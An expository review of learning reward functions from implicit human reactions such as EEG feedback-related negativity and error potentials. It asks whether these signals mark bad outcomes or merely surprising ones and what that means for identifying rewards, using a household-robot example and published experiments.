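# Reactions that mark surprise rather than approval, and which reward functions can be recovered from them

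## What a reaction can carry: value, expectation and surprise

Learning from implicit reactions trains a machine on responses that people do not intend as instruction, such as a change in brain activity, a startle, a shift of gaze or a facial movement. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (the robot or program that acts) tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Usually an engineer writes the rule that determines the reward. Here, sensors record how a person's body or brain responds as they watch the agent, and software converts the recording into the reward.

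Whether the agent does what the person wants depends on what the person's reaction expressed. A frown at a broken cup may well express that the outcome was bad. But people also jump, stare and show strong brain responses at events that are merely unexpected, including some welcome ones.

### Reward, policy, value and advantage

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step according to how good it is for the person the agent serves. A robot that carries cups might get +1 for delivering a cup and -1 for breaking one. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onwards if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. Standing in a doorway with an intact cup can have a high value even though the robot gets no reward there, because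 it is likely to deliver the cup soon.

The advantage of an action is the total reward expected after taking it, minus the value of the situation the agent is in when it acts. Suppose the robot can go through the hallway, where it delivers the cup nine times in ten, or over the kitchen step, where it succeeds five times in ten. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-1) = +0.8 for the hallway and 0 for the kitchen. A policy that picks each route half the time has a value of +0.4 at the start, so the hallway has an advantage of +0.4 and the kitchen has an advantage of -0.4. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the advantage as a measure of whether an action does better or worse than expected. Human reactions often depend on an expectation too, so they can be closer to advantages than to rewards, though they are easily mistaken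 for rewards. However, the expectation behind a reaction is the person's own and may not match the agent's value function.

### Reactions as a source of reward

The observer is the person whose reactions the sensors record. An implicit reaction, in the broad sense, is any bodily or neural response that the observer does not intend as feedback. Poole and Lee use "implicit" only for social cues such as facial expressions, and "intrinsic" for biological signals such as brain activity, but the problem of what a reaction means is the same for both. Learning a reward from such reactions means inferring the observer's hidden reward function from how the observer responds to what the agent does. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that this approach is appealing because it takes no extra effort from the observer, since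 people react anyway.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) note that demonstrations and spoken corrections can overload the teacher and exclude people with motor or speech impairments, so they use brain signals instead. This can work, at least in simulation. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles, using decoded brain responses as the reward. The arm clearly outperformed one that received only a sparse reward and did about as well as one with a dense reward, which engineers normally have to design by hand.

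In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put people in a driving simulator behind a car that braked without warning, and recorded their brains' electrical responses at the scalp. The best-known part of such responses, the P3, is a positive peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an event, and it is larger when the event is rare or unexpected. The team trained a neural network to predict from the road scene whether the response would be strong. They then subtracted that prediction from a driving agent's reward, and the agent got better at avoiding collisions.

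The penalty makes sense on that road because a lead car that brakes suddenly is always a hazard, so surprise and danger occur together. In other settings, a surprising event may be harmless or even welcome. A robot that finished the dishes an hour early might draw the same kind of response and receive the same penalty.

### One robot, two observers

A household robot receives a reward of +1 if it succeeds at a task and -1 if it fails. A confident observer gives success a probability of 0.9, and a doubtful observer gives it 0.1. Each observer's expected value, m, is the average reward they anticipate before they see the outcome, which is +0.8 for the confident observer and -0.8 for the doubtful one.

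Valence is whether the outcome is good or bad for the observer, regardless of how expected it was. The signed prediction error, d, is the reward received minus the reward expected, so it is positive when the outcome is better than the observer expected. The unsigned prediction error is the absolute value of d, which much of the brain literature calls a salience prediction error. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the event. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, as in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*.

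| Case | Observer | Expected value m | Reward | Signed prediction error d | Size of d | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | confident | +0.8 | +1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 bits |
| Unexpected success | doubtful | -0.8 | +1 | +1.8 | 1.8 | 3.32 bits |
| Expected failure | doubtful | -0.8 | -1 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 bits |
| Unexpected failure | confident | +0.8 | -1 | -1.8 | 1.8 | 3.32 bits |

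The two successes have the same valence, but the unexpected success is as surprising as the unexpected failure. If the four cases are equally common, software that receives only the size of d can do no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

The confident observer is surprised only by failures, so software trained on that person's reactions could detect failures perfectly while tracking only surprise. Nobody could tell this from the confident observer's reactions alone. Applied to the doubtful observer, who is surprised by successes, the software would be wrong every time.

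The signed prediction error has the same sign as the valence in all four rows, but its size doesn't match the size of the reward. The unexpected success produces an error nine times as large as the expected one, though both are worth +1. The signs agree only because the robot has just two possible outcomes. If it could also do half the job, for a reward of +0.5, the confident observer, who expected +0.8, would have a negative error of -0.3 for a good outcome.

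This kind of signal also fades as the observer learns. The standard biological example is the dopamine neuron. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, these neurons become more active when a reward is better than predicted and less active when it is worse, and they do not respond to a fully predicted reward.

Reported feelings show a similar pattern. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars and asked them every three or four trials how happy they were. People were happier after wins than after losses, so the ratings did reflect valence. But the ratings followed the gap between the outcome and the estimated chance of winning more closely than they followed a prediction error that included the points at stake.

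Blain and Rutledge fitted a model to people's bets in which the estimated chance of winning moves after each race by a fixed share of the error. That share averaged 0.16 when the odds were stable. If the doubtful observer of the robot learned at that rate, d would be +1.8 for the first success and about +0.3 for the eleventh in a row, although the robot would have earned +1 each time.

### More than one kind of surprise

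In the table, the size of d and the surprisal rise and fall together because the example has two outcomes, worth +1 and -1. The size of d therefore always equals twice the probability that the observer gave to the outcome that did not happen, so d's size and the surprisal each determine the other. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and calls two of them indistinguishable when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. An experiment with this robot could never establish whether a reaction follows the size of d or the surprisal.

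With richer outcomes, surprisal and d need not rise together. Suppose the robot puts a cup on the left shelf when it nearly always uses the right one, and the observer does not care which. The surprisal may be 3.32 bits while d is zero. In an even bet, either result has a surprisal of one bit whether the stake is one point or a hundred, but the size of d grows with the stake. In *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020) criticize much of the brain literature for overlooking this distinction.

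*Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* (Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff, 2020) illustrates the difference between reward prediction error and surprise with an investor who wakes after several years to find that a stock has shot up. The reward prediction error is the gap between the estimated price and the real one. The jump is surprising because it is rare, and an equally rare crash would have the same surprisal.

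Some definitions of surprise concern belief instead. Bayesian surprise, one of those that Modirshanechi and colleagues compare, is how much an event changes what the observer believes. An observer who is certain that the robot fails exactly one time in ten learns nothing about its reliability from a single failure, although the failure carries 3.32 bits of surprisal. A newcomer with no settled opinion may change their beliefs a great deal after the same failure. So two people who mind a failure equally can still react to it differently.

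### Arousal and confusion

Arousal is the degree of bodily activation, and both very good and very bad events can raise it. In *Read My Face*, participants gave unpleasant pictures an average arousal rating of 5.79, pleasant ones 4.56 and neutral ones 2.04. Skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that depends on sweat, rose more for emotional pictures than for neutral ones in *Facial thermal variations*, but it did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant pictures.

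Arousal therefore tends to form a V when plotted against valence. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* cites an analysis of eight datasets in which Kuppens and colleagues found this relation consistent but weak on average. Arousal can also occur without surprise. An observer may be on edge every time a robot carries a hot pan past a child, no matter how many earlier trips have gone well.

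*The Confrustion Constellation*, a review of research on confusion and frustration in learning, cites the psychologist Silvia's view that confusion arises when something seems very new and hard to comprehend. *Surprise, Curiosity, and Confusion Promote Knowledge Exploration* describes confusion as likely to follow surprise, though curiosity may follow instead. People tend to find confusion unpleasant. In *Measuring aesthetic emotions*, an analysis of questionnaire answers grouped the items about confusion with the negative emotions, but not the items about surprise.

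Confusion is a tempting but risky proxy for disapproval. A robot that takes an odd detour around a wet floor may baffle and slightly annoy an observer, even though it did what the observer would have wanted. The annoyance comes from not understanding the robot, and an explanation would resolve that.

### What unlimited data could settle

More data does not always resolve these confusions. Suppose the sensors measured only the size of d, without noise and for an unlimited time. An observer who values failure at +1 and success at -1, and who also gives success a probability of 0.9, expects a reward of -0.8. A success then produces a d of -0.2 and a failure a d of +1.8. The sizes are the same as for the confident observer in the table, so nobody could tell from them whether an observer wants the robot to succeed or to fail.

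A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, exactly or up to differences that do not matter for the task. The ambiguity set contains all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Here it includes a reward function and its exact opposite, which is a harmful ambiguity, but other ambiguities are harmless. For example, reactions that revealed only valence would leave open whether success is worth +1 or +10, but a robot with a single task would behave the same way in both cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the general condition that ambiguity is not a problem when every compatible reward function leads to the same outcome. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines identifiability and the ambiguity set formally by treating the data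 as a function of the true reward.

### From event to behaviour

The experiment by Santaniello and colleagues includes most of the steps that turn a reaction into a change in behaviour. They used existing recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a robot arm as it fetched a cube. The recordings were made with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which picks up slow changes in blood flow in the brain. In the watching task, the arm made good and bad moves about equally often. A decoder, a learned function that estimates reward or a related quantity from a recorded reaction, sorted the recordings into good and bad moves with moderate success. They then used its output to adjust the training of a simulated robot. Training improved when the output changed the robot's estimates of the value of its actions, but barely improved when it changed the reward itself.

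The decoder's training labels came from comparing each move with a near-optimal policy. Santaniello and colleagues concede that these labels may not match what the participants thought of the moves. The data they describe also do not include what the participants expected. A bad move could have stood out in the recordings because the participant disliked it or because the participant had not expected it, and the decoder's score is compatible with both.

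With expectation included, the chain runs from event to expectation, reaction, decoder, learned reward and behaviour. The household robot shows how an error early in the chain can affect behaviour. The robot succeeds in front of the doubtful observer, who expected -0.8 and is startled. A decoder trained on confident observers, who are startled only by failures, converts this reaction into a reward of -1, so the robot does less of what had just worked.

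## Whether the brain's response to feedback marks bad outcomes or unexpected ones

A reaction that tracked valence, or at least the signed prediction error, would not have penalized the household robot for succeeding. For over twenty years, the best-known candidate for such a reaction has been the feedback-related negativity (FRN), a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp about 200 to 350 milliseconds after a person learns an outcome. Researchers still disagree about whether it marks bad outcomes or unexpected ones.

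They measure it with electroencephalography (EEG), the kind of scalp recording used in the driving experiment. A recording of a single trial is noisy, so researchers usually line up many trials at the moment of feedback and average them. Many then subtract the average for good outcomes from the average for bad ones and call the dip in the result the FRN. A change in either average can produce this dip, though. Some researchers now think that much of it comes from good outcomes, which push the voltage up, and they call this effect the reward positivity. Stewardson and Sambrook (2023), in *Valence precedes value in neural encoding of prediction error*, found the two names used in so many conflicting senses that they avoid both except when discussing other people's work.

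### Three accounts of the FRN

In 2002, Holroyd and Coles proposed that the FRN reflects the signed prediction error, d. On their reinforcement-learning account, dopamine drops after an outcome that is worse than predicted, and this drop produces the FRN when it reaches the middle of the frontal lobe. The voltage should then be lowest after outcomes much worse than expected and highest after outcomes much better than expected.

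The salience account links the FRN to how surprising an outcome is, whether the outcome is good or bad. It fits the predicted response-outcome model of Alexander and Brown, in which the same part of the brain learns which outcomes usually follow an action and responds when something else happens. Under a third proposal, independent coding, the FRN depends only on whether the outcome is good or bad, while the P3, the later positive wave from the driving experiment, grows with the size of the prediction error.

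Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, compare what the three accounts predict. For the household robot and its two observers, the predictions come out like this:

| Case | d | FRN if it follows d | FRN if it follows the size of d | FRN under independent coding | P3 under independent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
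| Expected success | +0.2 | weak | weak | absent | small |
| Unexpected success | +1.8 | weakest | strong | absent | large |
| Expected failure | -0.2 | slightly stronger | weak | present | small |
| Unexpected failure | -1.8 | strongest | strong | present | large |

The accounts disagree most about unexpected successes. If the salience account is right, a decoder that uses only the FRN will confuse them with unexpected failures.

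Experiments on expectation have had conflicting results. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, describe one by Oliveira and colleagues in which people judged whether their own response was correct and then found out whether it was. An FRN followed unexpected feedback, whether good or bad, as the salience account predicts. But Hajcak and colleagues found in two experiments that the FRN did not depend on how expected the outcome was, which fits independent coding better.

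### Why researchers turned to pain

In many of these experiments, a typical trial ended with either a small win of money or nothing, and the voltage is usually lower after nothing. This could be because getting nothing is the bad outcome, or because something the person was waiting for failed to arrive. Electric shocks can separate these explanations, because a shock that fails to arrive is a good outcome. The voltage would be lower when the shock comes if the FRN followed d, and lower when the shock doesn't come if it followed arrival.

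A response to the arrival of an outcome is easily mistaken for a response to surprise. Suppose a person values a shock at -1 and no shock at 0, and expects a shock half the time, so the expected value is -0.5. Then d is -0.5 if the shock comes and +0.5 if it does not. A response that followed only the size of d would be the same in both cases, because the size is 0.5 either way. The delivery error, by contrast, is the amount delivered minus the amount predicted, whether or not the person wants it. It is +0.5 when the shock comes and -0.5 when it does not. The delivery error has the same sign as d for money and the opposite sign for pain. Researchers have used the label "salience prediction error" for both the size of d and the delivery error, which makes the debate harder to follow.

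Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy tested this in 2013, with money in one session and pain in another. According to Mulligan and Hajcak, in *The electrocortical response to rewarding and aversive feedback*, a cue on each trial set an expectation, and feedback then showed whether the money or the shock would come. The voltage was lower after an unexpected omission than after an unexpected delivery, for both money and pain. This contradicts the reinforcement-learning account, which predicts the opposite for pain. Stewardson and Sambrook, in *Reward, salience and agency in event related potentials*, list three later experiments that also found the opposite of what that account predicts, including one with unpleasant tastes and one with bursts of noise.

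Huang and Yu worried that the result might have more to do with the difference between money and pain than with the difference between wanted and unwanted outcomes, so they used money throughout. Fifteen people saw a pie chart that gave the true odds of an outcome, 70% or 30%. On some trials they then learned whether they had won between 10 and 39 yuan or nothing, and on others whether they had lost such a sum or nothing. The average voltage was 0.32 microvolts when the win or loss was omitted and 2.07 when it was delivered. The gap was larger for losses than for wins. Avoiding a loss, the best result available on those trials, drew a more negative response than the loss itself.

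Huang and Yu conclude that the FRN reflects whether an outcome is more or less than expected, rather than better or worse. Their results do not quite fit this. If the voltage followed the delivery error, it should be higher after a rare delivery than after a common one. Instead, rare outcomes gave lower voltages on average (0.57 microvolts against 1.82), and Huang and Yu found no significant sign that this depended on whether the outcome was a delivery or an omission. Omission and rarity therefore look like they have separate effects, although an experiment with fifteen people could easily miss an interaction between them. Stewardson and Sambrook add that it is unclear whether losing money counts as an event that occurs, like a shock, or as the omission of something people want.

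Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, looked for a similar pattern with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which locates brain activity better than EEG does. The 30 people in their analysis saw a pie chart that showed a 25% or 75% chance of receiving a banknote or, in other runs, a shock to the hand. They pressed a button to predict whether it would come, which did not affect the outcome. Gu and colleagues coded both the outcome and the prediction as 1 for a banknote or shock and 0 for none, then subtracted the prediction from the outcome to get the prediction error. Activity in the fusiform gyrus on both sides, the right middle frontal gyrus and the left cingulate gyrus rose with this number for both money and shocks. No region's activity rose with it for one and fell with it for the other, which a reward prediction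 error would require.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Gu and colleagues calculated the effect from unexpected outcomes, where the error can only be +1, when something came, or -1, when nothing came. A region that responded more to "yes" than to "no" would show the same effect. "Yes" was a fully blue circle and "no" a fully grey one, and the effect was strongest in the fusiform gyrus, which helps process what people see. The pattern also did not appear in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers consider the source of the FRN.

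### Results that favour good and bad

Mulligan and Hajcak let people choose and found the opposite of what Talmi and colleagues had found. Forty-one students picked one of two doors on each trial. In one version of the task they then gained 50 cents or lost 25, and in the other they were safe or received a shock to the wrist. Between 250 and 350 milliseconds after feedback, the voltage averaged 17.7 microvolts for gains and safety and 13.2 for losses and shocks, and the gap did not differ significantly between versions. The delivery error cannot explain this, because safety is the absence of a shock. Heydari and Holroyd had earlier reported the same pattern with money and mild shocks in a virtual maze task.

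However, good and bad outcomes were equally likely behind the doors, so the size of d was about the same for both and cancelled out of the comparison. A response to surprise could therefore have been present without affecting the result. Mulligan and Hajcak themselves call for a repeat in which the odds vary. They also used a green upward arrow for the good outcome and a red downward arrow for the bad one in both versions, so part of the gap might come from the arrows.

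Sambrook and Goslin's 2015 meta-analysis covered 55 studies, which had placed the FRN anywhere between 100 and 600 milliseconds after feedback. Two teams could therefore measure different mixtures of brain activity, call both the FRN, and reach opposite conclusions. To avoid this problem, Sambrook and Goslin worked from the published waveforms instead of the reported statistics. According to Stewardson and Sambrook, three effects appeared together between 240 and 340 milliseconds: the response differed between good and bad outcomes, it differed between large and small prediction errors, and the gap between good and bad outcomes was wider when the errors were large.

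The reinforcement-learning account predicts the widening gap. A response to valence alone would leave the gap the same at every size, and a response to size alone would shift the responses to good and bad outcomes equally, producing no gap. But the meta-analysis also found an effect of size in the same window, which gives some support to the salience account. It remains unclear why the experiments with pain and noise found responses in opposite directions.

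### People who choose and people who watch

Stewardson and Sambrook noticed that in all four experiments where the response reversed for unpleasant outcomes, participants only watched what happened to them, while in the two where it did not reverse, participants made choices. To test whether this difference caused the reversal, they had people do both in a single experiment and obtained usable data from 45 students.

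On money trials, students either heard a cash till and won two pence or heard nothing. On noise trials, they heard either a burst of white noise or nothing. A symbol indicated the outcome beforehand, and the team measured the brain's response to that symbol. When students had a choice, they pressed one of two keys, one of which led to the symbol for the better outcome 60% of the time and the other 40%. When they had no choice, the symbols appeared without a key press, and the better one came up on 55% of trials.

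When students chose, bad outcomes produced a lower voltage than good ones for both money and noise. When they only watched, the difference remained for money but disappeared for noise. The noise difference had reversed in the earlier experiments, but here it did not reverse significantly. The responses to money and noise did still differ from each other.

Stewardson and Sambrook explain this with two overlapping responses. One follows the sign of d and is strong mainly in people who choose. The other is weaker and earlier, and depends on whether something arrives. The two responses shift the voltage in the same direction for money and in opposite directions for noise. The timing supports this. When students chose, the difference between good and bad outcomes lasted from 210 to 270 milliseconds for money but from 270 to 320 for noise, as expected if an opposing response cancelled the early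 part for noise. They suggest that the reversal was missing because people who only watch still respond somewhat to the sign of d. They admit that the same should then have happened in the four earlier experiments, and it did not.

Someone watching a household robot is more like the students who watched than those who chose. If the result carries over, the observer's FRN might differ between a cup of tea that arrives and one that does not, but be much the same whether a pan of hot oil spills or stays upright. This would be a problem, since spills and burns are among the first things a household robot should learn to avoid. But the students watched symbols with no agent behind them, and people who follow a machine's actions may react differently, so recordings from such people are a better test.

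A person's beliefs about the outcome may matter, as well as whether they act. In *Action or Stimulus*, Albrecht, Ghio and Bellebaum (2026) had 43 people choose between two unfamiliar characters by pressing a left or right key, for a gain of four cents or a loss of two. One character and one key each led to a gain in 65% of trials, so the feedback could be about the character or the key. The researchers told one group that the characters mattered and the other that the keys did. The difference in the FRN between gains and losses was larger in people who took into account the connection between feedback and their own action, whether feedback came after one second or seven.

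Everyone in that experiment pressed keys, so it had no participants who only watched. But in an earlier experiment that Albrecht and colleagues describe, signs of a prediction error were weaker when people learned about stimuli without having to respond than when they learned about their own actions. An observer who told the robot which route to take, and feels partly responsible for the broken cup, might therefore show a clearer brain response to good and bad outcomes than one who happens to be in the room. Nobody has shown this in these experiments, but a study could easily vary how involved the observer is.

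### Two unsigned responses that add up to a signed one

Hoy, Steiner and Knight instead used only wins and losses, made each sometimes expected and sometimes surprising, and then tried to separate the overlapping brain responses.

The experiment had 32 participants, a first group of 15 and a second of 17 to check the results. They watched lights travel around a circle and pressed a button when they thought one second had passed. The lights stopped partway, so people had to rely on feedback to learn the timing. A grey zone showed the margin of error allowed on each trial. A press inside the zone won 100 points, and a press outside lost 100. In easy blocks, the zone shrank by 3 milliseconds after each win and grew by 12 after each loss, so its size would stay steady on average if people won four times in five. In hard blocks, it shrank by 12 milliseconds after each win and grew by 3 after each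 loss. People succeeded on average 82.7% of the time in easy blocks and 18.1% in hard ones.

Each person is therefore in nearly the same position as the robot's confident observer during easy blocks and its doubtful observer during hard ones. With a win worth +1 and a loss worth -1, the expected value at those average rates is about +0.65 in easy blocks and -0.64 in hard ones. A win therefore gives a d of about +0.35 in an easy block and +1.64 in a hard one, while a loss gives about -1.65 in an easy block and -0.36 in a hard one. A random 12% of trials had a neutral outcome worth no points, which was worse than expected in an easy block and better than expected in a hard one.

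Hoy and colleagues did not rely on block averages. For each person, they estimated the chance of winning from the width of the zone on that trial, and so obtained a separate d for every press. They then applied regression to the single trials. At each moment from 50 to 500 milliseconds after feedback, they fitted an equation of roughly this form:

voltage = constant + b₁ × m + b₂ × d + b₃ × |d| + b₄ × (probability of the outcome)

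The constant could differ from person to person. The coefficient b₂ shows how the voltage changes with the signed error when the other quantities stay fixed, and b₃ shows how it changes with the size of the error. Averages over a fixed window cannot separate these two effects in this way. When the team tried two conventional measures of the FRN on their own data, one seemed to depend on probability and the other on the size of d. Neither effect appeared in both groups.

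Hoy and colleagues' initial regression results, taken alone, would have supported a signed FRN followed by an unsigned P3. The effect of signed error peaked at 216 milliseconds at an electrode over the front of the head, with a coefficient of 4.57, and worse-than-expected outcomes lowered the voltage. The size of the error had its largest effect at 308 milliseconds, over the back of the head, with a coefficient of 1.70, and larger errors raised the voltage whatever their sign. A third effect, at 380 milliseconds and toward the front, depended on how rare the outcome was. Equations that included prediction errors also fitted the recordings better than those with only the outcomes and their probabilities.

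They then analysed better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes separately. Among the worse ones, a larger error went with a lower voltage at the front at 216 milliseconds. Among the better ones, a larger error went with a higher voltage, in a slower wave that peaked toward the back at 312 milliseconds but had already begun in the earlier window. The response to bad surprises appeared at 4 to 8 cycles per second, and the response to good surprises at 1 to 4. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the signed effect was an artefact of the overlap between these two responses, each of which grows with the size of the error but does not encode its sign.

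Suppose one response lowers the voltage by a × |d| after bad surprises only, and another raises it by b × |d| after good surprises only. Their sum is a × d when d is negative and b × d when d is positive. If a and b are equal, the sum is a straight line through zero, exactly as if a single response followed d.

The reverse illusion is possible too. Sambrook and Goslin point out that a truly signed response, combined with one that follows only size, can look like a response to good surprises alone. If the voltage is d + |d|, for instance, it equals 2d after good surprises and zero after bad ones. In general, the total of the two one-sided responses can also be written as

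(a + b)/2 × d + (b - a)/2 × |d|

so one electrode at one moment can never show which description is the true one. The case for two separate responses has to come from differences in timing, location and rhythm, which is the kind of evidence that Hoy and colleagues offer.

Other experiments have found clearer evidence of a response to the size of good surprises than to the size of bad ones. In *Principal Components Analysis of Reward Prediction Errors in a Reinforcement Learning Task*, Sambrook and Goslin used a statistical method that splits the waveform into parts that rise and fall together. Of their 87 participants, 45 received numbers between 23 and 82 after each key press. In some blocks they earned money if the total reached 3,000, and in others they lost money if it did, so the same high number could be good or bad depending on the block. The other 42 saw ones and sixes with varying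 odds. One component, at about 330 milliseconds and in the slow rhythm, tracked the size of good surprises. Other components tracked the size of surprises whether they were good or bad, but none tracked the size of bad surprises specifically. Stewardson and Sambrook's experiment on choosing also found a response to the size of good surprises that was common to money and noise, though it came later, from 370 to 570 milliseconds. They found no response to the size of bad surprises that was common to both.

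Twenty-two of Hoy's participants also did a second task in which they pressed a button whenever they heard a rare tone, with no reward at stake. People with a stronger early response to the tone tended to have a stronger early response to feedback, especially when the feedback was worse than expected. Hoy and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the FRN belongs to a family of responses to events that call for an adjustment. In their timing task, people should press earlier or later after a miss but can mostly carry on as before after a hit. In tasks where the odds can change, a surprising win may also call for a change of plan, and several teams have recorded an FRN after such wins.

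### Reading a sign from two responses

The word "artefact" is perhaps too discouraging for someone who wants to build a decoder. If bad surprises produce one response and good surprises another, a decoder that could tell the two apart would recover d just as well as one that read a single signed response. It would get the sign of the error from which response occurred, and the size from the height of that response.

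It does matter how cleanly the two separate. Hoy and colleagues saw weak dips after wins as well, and they fitted their equations to about 600 trials per person, whereas a robot may have to interpret a person's response to a single event, such as a broken cup. The response's link with adjustment could also cause errors. An observer who doubts the robot and then sees it succeed has nothing to complain about, but does have a reason to revise their opinion of it. If this revision is enough to produce the response that usually follows bad surprises, the decoder would again mistake the success for a failure.

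Even a perfect reading would give the sign of d rather than valence. Stewardson and Sambrook's 2023 meta-analysis separated the two by comparing experiments in which any trial could end in a gain or a loss with others in which people knew beforehand which was at stake. In the second kind, a small loss is good news because the alternative was a larger one. Stewardson and Sambrook found an early response that depended only on the outcomes possible on that trial, and a later one that depended on the range of outcomes in the whole experiment. The early response to a robot doing half a job might therefore mark the result as bad when the alternative was a finished job and as good when the alternative was a broken cup, though the observer is equally well off in both cases.

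The expectation that enters d can also change just before the result appears. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2021), 40 people pressed a button at a target time, then guessed how far off they were and rated their confidence before seeing the result. The FRN was stronger when the result was worse than the person's guess. The actual size of the mistake had no detectable effect once the analysis accounted for this comparison. A later wave, an early form of the P3 called the P3a, was larger when the result was further from the guess in either direction, and when confidence was higher.

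One of these two measures can be zero while the other is large. A person who expects to land 200 milliseconds early and lands 200 milliseconds late has predicted the size of the mistake exactly, so d is zero, but the result is still a surprise. Frömer and colleagues did not analyse good and bad surprises separately, so their signed effect could also be the sum of two unsigned ones. When people had predicted their mistakes correctly, a large mistake drew no detectably stronger FRN than a small one, although the later P3 waves still varied with the size of the mistake. The FRN result matters more for inferring rewards, because an observer who watches the cup slip from the gripper may expect the damage before the cup lands, and a decoder that uses only the FRN to the crash could then underestimate it.

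The response also depends on what people are trying to do. In a 2020 experiment by Gu, Liu and colleagues, which Stewardson and Sambrook describe, instructions that stressed accurate prediction reversed the direction of the FRN for monetary losses, and instructions to focus on reward restored it. So if the robot breaks a plate, an observer who is curious about what it will do next could respond in the opposite way to one who just wants the dishes done.

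## Error potentials in people who watch machines

Engineers who want a reward from brain activity have mostly gone ahead despite the unresolved dispute over the FRN. They record error potentials, which are changes in electrical activity at the scalp after a person makes or sees an error, and train a classifier on whatever differences it can find between responses to wrong and right actions. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes "error potentials" as an umbrella term for responses from many kinds of experiment. For example, when a computer misreads a person's mental command, the average response to errors minus the average response to correct actions has a peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger dip at about 250 and another large peak at about 320.

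People who only watch a machine respond to its errors in a similar way. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review of research on people who supervise machines, reports that most studies found at least one of the two components that usually follow another person's error. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the response tends to be smaller in people who monitor a device than in people who control it, so a classifier has a weaker signal to detect in someone observing a robot.

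### From a watched action to a reward

Early experiments used error potentials as the only reward, in tasks with two actions and few situations. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used somewhat harder tasks. Five people silently watched a computer agent play three games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding its way through a maze. The agent acted every 1.5 seconds. The software marked the time of each action on the EEG, so the team could extract the 800 milliseconds around each action and measure the voltage against a baseline from just before it.

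They labelled each of these segments right or wrong according to whether the agent's move was correct in the game, then averaged the responses to each kind of move. The classifier used these averages as templates to score new segments. They measured its performance as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong move as more error-like than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability was 0.89 for the maze, 0.83 for the egg and 0.77 for the cursor. In the simplest version of their system, the agent receives the game's own reward, with a penalty subtracted whenever the classifier detects an error potential.

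As in the experiment by Santaniello and colleagues, there is no record here of what the observer expected, and the classifier can use any difference between the two sets of segments. If wrong moves are rare, surprise is one such difference. The segments are long enough to include the P3, so a classifier could do well on that response alone.

A decoder could also rely on eye movements, because the eyes may follow a wrong move in a different direction from a right one. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements have consistently had little influence on the decoding, and researchers can balance the directions of right and wrong moves. It is harder to rule out an effect of how rare the wrong moves are.

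### Rare errors and common ones

Before use, a decoder needs a calibration session in which the researchers know which actions are wrong. *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control* notes that correct actions usually far outnumber errors in this research. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors*, people watched an autonomous agent that was supposed to move an object along a marked path. Errors made up 23.3% of trials on average, which gives an error a surprisal of about 2.1 bits and a correct move about 0.4 bits. Errors also never came twice in a row, so an attentive observer could have been certain after each one that the next move would be correct.

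A simple model shows why one such session cannot separate error from surprise. Suppose the response grows by e when an action is wrong, and by k for every bit of surprisal. The gap between the average responses to wrong and right actions is then

gap = e + k × (surprisal of wrong actions - surprisal of right actions)

A session with a single error rate yields a single gap, which could come from e, from k or from both. Sessions with different error rates can tell them apart, provided that people's expectations match the frequencies they see:

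| Share of wrong actions | Surprisal of a wrong action | Surprisal of a right action | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits | e + 2.00k |
| 40% | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits | e + 0.58k |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | e |
| 70% | 0.51 bits | 1.74 bits | e - 1.22k |

If the response followed only surprise, e would be zero, so the gap would vanish at 50% and reverse at 70%. If it followed only error, the gap would be the same in every row.

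In their review, Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that rarity alone cannot explain error potentials. They describe two experiments, with error rates of 50% and 40%, that both produced error potentials much like those found with rarer errors, but smaller. This fits a response that reflects both surprise and disapproval.

Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018), in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, made errors more common than successes. In a virtual-reality room, 25 young adults watched from a first-person viewpoint as an avatar's arm reached for a glass and missed in 70% of trials. According to Pezzetta's doctoral thesis, between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the arm began to go off course, the voltage over the front and middle of the head averaged 1.76 microvolts for misses and 3.54 for successful grasps. The early dip therefore still marked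 errors even though they were the usual outcome.

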